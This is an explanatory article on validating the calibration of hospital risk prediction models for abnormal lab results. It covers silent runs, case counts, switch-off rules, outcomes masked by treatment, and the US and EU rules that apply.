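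| Likely range at a single practice (95%) | 0.43 to 2.53 | 0.52 to 2.32 | 0.56 to 2.38 |
| Discrimination (C-statistic, comparable to AUROC) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

On average, the one-year predictions were almost exactly right, and at ten years 16% more patients had high potassium than the model predicted. But the second row shows that results at a single practice could be far from the average. If the model predicted 20 cases in a year, a practice might see anywhere from about 9 to 51. Results varied most among small practices.

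Testing habits probably affected the ten-year result. More than 95% of the development patients had an electrolyte test during follow-up, compared with 80% of the validation patients. Less testing should mean fewer recorded cases, but the validation patients still had more than the model predicted, so the model probably understates the true risk by more than 16%. Wang and colleagues also criticise an earlier model, built for patients starting similar drugs, because its developers excluded the 24% of patients who died or had no potassium check in the first year.

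The team's companion model for low sodium had the opposite pattern, with a ratio of 0.86 at one year and 1.00 at ten years. A hospital therefore has to check calibration for the period its doctors care about.

Deniz and colleagues tested their calcium model on 2,751 patients at one other hospital. The model predicts the ionised calcium level itself, so they measured calibration by fitting a straight line to measured against predicted calcium. The slope was 0.934 for gradient boosting and 0.873 for a simple linear equation. With a slope of 0.873, two patients whose predictions differ by 0.100 mmol/L have measured levels that differ by about 0.087 mmol/L on average, so the predictions were slightly too spread out. These slopes are on a calcium scale, so they can't be compared with slopes on the log-odds scale, such as the 0.11 of the intensive care glucose model.

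Both versions also overestimated calcium by about 0.02 mmol/L, so they could miss some patients just below the cut-off for low calcium. The AUROC of the gradient boosting model, which measures only how well it ranks patients, rose from 0.798 to 0.818. Someone who looked only at AUROC would have concluded that the model worked better at the second hospital.

Both hospitals in the study by Deniz's team used the same laboratory machines, an advantage most hospitals lack. The study also included only patients whose ionised calcium a doctor had measured. The model is meant to help decide who needs that measurement, so both hospitals' data leave out the patients without one, who matter most for its use. One extra hospital also gives only one estimate of the error. The range across practices in the STRATIFY study is wide, so a third hospital could differ from both.

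### Past records, then a silent run

The cheapest check a hospital can run is to apply the model to its own admissions from the past two or three years. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends that developers run equivalent tests before any clinical evaluation, training on older data and testing on recent data, and training at one institution and testing at another. The hospital's own test should use recent patients whose data the developers never saw.

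A model can look more accurate on past records than it would be on live data, because the records may contain information that wasn't available at the time. Suppose a model makes its predictions at midnight. A nurse takes a blood sample at 23:40, and the laboratory reports a potassium of 7.2 at 00:30. If the record stores the result under the time of the sample, the model appears to predict the high potassium when its input already included the result. On live data, it wouldn't have the result yet.

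A silent run catches this kind of error. The model runs on live data, and the software stores each prediction and its inputs without showing them to staff. A month later, analysts run the model again on the same patients, using the finished records, and compare the two sets of predictions. Any difference points to data that arrived late, changed or went missing.

This comparison doesn't need any cases of high potassium, so a few weeks are enough. The average prediction can also reveal a fault. If the model gave past patients an average risk of 0.9% but gives live patients 0.4%, an input has probably failed to reach it. The outcomes collected during a silent run are also useful because no alert has yet changed anyone's treatment.

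### Checking the threshold and the patient groups

The hospital should next compare predicted and observed risk on either side of the threshold. In the invented population of 10,000 patients, with a 10% threshold for an urgent potassium test, the nearest groups are 500 patients with a 5% risk and 300 with a 20% risk. The 95% intervals for their observed rates are about 3% to 7% and 15% to 25%, so each group is clearly on the right side of the threshold. A quarter as many patients, with about 60 cases in total, would be just enough to show this.

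Checking calibration by ward and patient group takes more data. Bakumenko and colleagues advise deciding with clinicians which groups matter. For potassium, these would include people with kidney disease, people taking drugs that raise potassium, and intensive care patients. Analysts can calculate the observed-to-expected ratio for each group.

Small groups can have alarming ratios by chance. If 200 cases are spread evenly over five wards, each ward has 40, and a perfectly calibrated model could easily have a ratio from 0.73 to 1.36 on a single ward. With 20 groups, about one will fall outside its 95% range even if the model is perfectly calibrated. An unusual ratio is worth acting on when it is far from 1, when it persists in later patients, or when there is a clinical reason for it, as with the kidney disease patients in the earlier example.

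A fixed checklist can miss all of this. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) scored models of chronic kidney disease on eight criteria, including an AUROC of at least 0.85, an ECE of at most 0.10 and 90% coverage for conformal prediction sets. The models were trained on data from 400 patients, most of whom had the disease. On 97 American hospital patients, with seven of the 24 inputs missing, their AUROCs fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58, and all of them failed. This was a stress test on tiny datasets, so it is weak evidence about real kidney models.

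The criteria would be far too lenient for a rare abnormality. A model that gave every patient a 0.9% risk of severe hyperkalaemia and always returned the set "normal" would meet all eight criteria except the one for AUROC, as long as no patient group had a rate above about 6%.

### How many months does it take to collect enough cases?

Collecting the recommended 200 cases of a rare abnormality can take years. The table assumes a mid-sized hospital that admits 1,000 patients a month.

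| Outcome | Prevalence | Admissions for 100 cases | Months | Admissions for 200 cases | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium above 7 | 0.9% | 11,100 | 11 | 22,200 | 22 |
| Glucose below 3 | 1.2% | 8,300 | 8 | 16,700 | 17 |
| Platelets below 50, SickKids rate | 1.9% | 5,300 | 5 | 10,500 | 11 |
| Platelets below 50, MIMIC rate | 3.1% | 3,200 | 3 | 6,500 | 6 |
| Sodium below 125 | 0.24% | 41,700 | 42 | 83,300 | 83 |

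SickKids itself would need longer. Guo's data cover June 2018 to March 2023 and include 352 patients with a potassium above 7, or about six a month, so 200 cases took almost three years. (The data count only one admission per patient, so the wards saw somewhat more.)

The observed-to-expected ratio of a perfect model will usually fall between 0.82 and 1.22 with 100 cases, and between 0.87 and 1.15 with 200. Doubling the wait from 11 months to 22 therefore improves precision only modestly and gives little information about single wards.

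A hospital can shorten the wait by using past records, which may already cover several years, although older patients are less like current ones. Similar hospitals can pool their results, as long as they also compare them, since an average could hide differences as large as those between the STRATIFY practices. A hospital can also check a milder outcome that has more cases, such as a potassium of 6.0 or more, but a model that predicts this correctly can still be wrong about a potassium of 7.

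### Correcting the model and deciding when to switch it off

If the predictions are clearly too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate them on some of its past records and check the result on later ones. With 50 to 100 cases, it should adjust only the overall level of risk. A ratio of 1.1 based on 100 cases could be due to chance, so it isn't a reason to change the model.

Before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the model, the hospital should write a rule for switching it off. Based on Hoessly's two conditions, the rule could be to stop using the model once there is good evidence that the PPV is below the threshold or that the event rate among unflagged patients is above it.

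Monthly figures vary too much for this purpose. A hospital that expects nine cases of severe hyperkalaemia a month will see between 4 and 15 in most months by chance, giving an observed-to-expected ratio between 0.44 and 1.67. Over a year it expects 108 cases, and the ratio should stay between about 0.83 and 1.21.

A hospital needs a faster rule for detecting a broken data feed, and it can base that rule on the average prediction, which uses every patient. If the laboratory changes its code for potassium, the model may lose each patient's previous results, and the average predicted risk will shift within days. The hospital can switch the model off automatically when that average moves beyond a set limit, long before any outcome reveals the fault.

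### When treatment hides the outcome

Monitoring becomes harder once staff act on the predictions, because successful action prevents the outcome the model predicted. Suppose the invented model now predicts high potassium later in the stay. Staff review the drugs and diet of everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, and this prevents 60% of the cases among them.

| True risk without an alert | Patients | Cases without alerts | Cases with alerts | Rate seen in the data |
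|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 20% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 24 | 8% |

The model predicts 240 cases in the whole population and 144 occur, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.60. An analyst who didn't know about the drug reviews would conclude that the model overstates risk. Recalibrating it would lower the predicted risk for the 300 patients in the second row to 8%, which is below the threshold. Their alerts would stop, staff would stop reviewing their drugs, and 36 more of them would develop high potassium.

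Three precautions help:

- Analysts can monitor the patients who were not flagged. No alert changes their treatment, so 80 cases should still occur among the 9,500 in this population. A higher number means false reassurance.
- The hospital can record what staff did after each alert, so that analysts know which outcomes treatment may have prevented.
- The hospital can withhold a random share of alerts, say one in ten, and compare the outcomes. This is the most reliable method, but it is acceptable only while nobody knows whether the alerts help.

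Hospitals often have reason to doubt that a model's alerts will help patients. Bakhit and colleagues describe a multicentre randomised trial of alerts for kidney injury that showed no overall benefit and possible harm in some hospitals. For the 13 models in their review, no study had tested whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes.

Alerts can also make the model look better than it is. Staff who test flagged patients more often will find brief rises in potassium that they would otherwise have missed. If they also test unflagged patients less often, they will miss cases there, and the model will look better still. A hospital can guard against this by continuing to test a random sample of unflagged patients.

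### What standards and regulators require

TRIPOD+AI, a checklist published in 2024, lists 27 items that researchers should report about a prediction model. These include the performance measures they used, such as calibration, and the results with confidence intervals, both overall and for key patient groups. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging whether a study's design could have biased its results, treats calibration as part of a proper evaluation. Both apply to published studies, and neither prevents a hospital from using a model that fails them.

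Researchers often don't assess a model's calibration, test it prospectively or address its uncertainty. Of the 13 kidney injury models in Bakhit and colleagues' review, only two had a formal calibration assessment. One was well calibrated at every site, and the other overestimated risk. Only one study included a prospective test. Eniolade cites a review in which fewer than 4% of healthcare machine learning studies explicitly addressed uncertainty.

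Reviewers can be lenient as well. Bakhit's team used the older version of PROBAST and rated five of the 13 studies as having a low risk of bias, though four of those five had not reported calibration. The team rated the analysis as low risk whenever a model had been tested on new data with enough cases, even if the study reported only an AUROC.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which models count as medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in its current form on 29 January, bases the distinction partly on urgency. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from ordinary facts in the record, but the same software remains a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. By analogy, a model that predicts high potassium overnight is probably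 a device, while FDA would probably not enforce the requirements on a ten-year model like STRATIFY. Any software that analyses an ECG waveform is a device.

According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the 2026 guidance relaxed the 2022 version by dropping its statement that a risk score for a specific disease did not qualify for the exemption. To qualify, software should let clinicians review the basis of its advice. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the data and validation results, and a warning about gaps in the individual patient's data, such as missing values. Calibration is not among these recommendations, which aren't binding.

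A second American rule is about to end. Since January 2025, certified record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They include who built the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these "model cards" to a nutrition label when it wrote to ONC, the agency responsible. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, with some parts following on 1 January. It eliminates the model cards, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. A hospital that wants this information will then have to ask for it, preferably in the contract,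 and can also ask for calibration results, which the cards didn't guarantee.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI medical devices that need outside assessment as high-risk. Their developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, but the Act sets no standard for calibration. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted sets a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year. Bakumenko and colleagues describe the Act as based on principles, which leaves developers to work out the technical tests themselves.

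### Do these checks delay useful tools?

If a hospital requires proof of calibration and waits 22 months for 200 cases of severe hyperkalaemia, it will treat thousands of patients without a model that might have helped some of them. Doctors do not have to prove that their own estimates are calibrated, and for many uses a blood test will correct a wrong prediction within the hour. Paperwork may not help either. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the US agency justified dropping the model cards partly on the grounds that their clinical utility had not been demonstrated.

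In the invented population, at a 10% threshold, the calibrated model had a net benefit of 122 per 10,000 patients and the inflated model had a net benefit of −294. A hospital that didn't know which of the two models it had should launch it unchecked only if the chance that it was the calibrated one exceeded 294 / (294 + 122), or 71%.

But analysts could tell these models apart in a day, rather than 22 months, by checking them against 1,000 past potassium results. The inflated model would predict about 223 high results, and about 24 would occur. With 24 cases, the analysts could still be wrong about everyone's odds by a factor of 1.6, but in this population an error of that size wouldn't move any patient across the threshold. In a real population it would move some, mostly patients whose true risk is between 6% and 15%. Whether to test those patients is a close choice anyway, since testing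 90 patients with an 11% risk gains the equivalent of only one case found.

Large errors therefore show up quickly, and the errors that take years to detect usually do less harm. A hospital can decide how much evidence to require based on the action the model will prompt. For a prompt to order a blood test, a check on past records and a few weeks of silent running may be enough, with closer monitoring after launch. Giving insulin before the result comes back would need far stronger evidence, including a trial.

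Goodman and Morgan reply more broadly in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026). They welcome much of what the new tools offer. But they argue that when tools can reach clinics without FDA review, researchers have to find the problems instead, and can do so only if companies share their data. Otherwise, they warn, careful review may not happen until patients have been harmed. They also doubt that companies will build more cautious models without pressure from regulators.

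A hospital has the least reason to move quickly when it wants to use low predictions to skip tests, because the mistakes then stay hidden. In the invented population, 7,000 patients have a predicted risk below 1%, and 15 of them (0.2%) have high potassium. If staff kept testing everyone until they had 10,000 results, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 0.1% to 0.35%. With only 1,000 results, the group would contain one or two cases, and the true rate could be nearly 1%.
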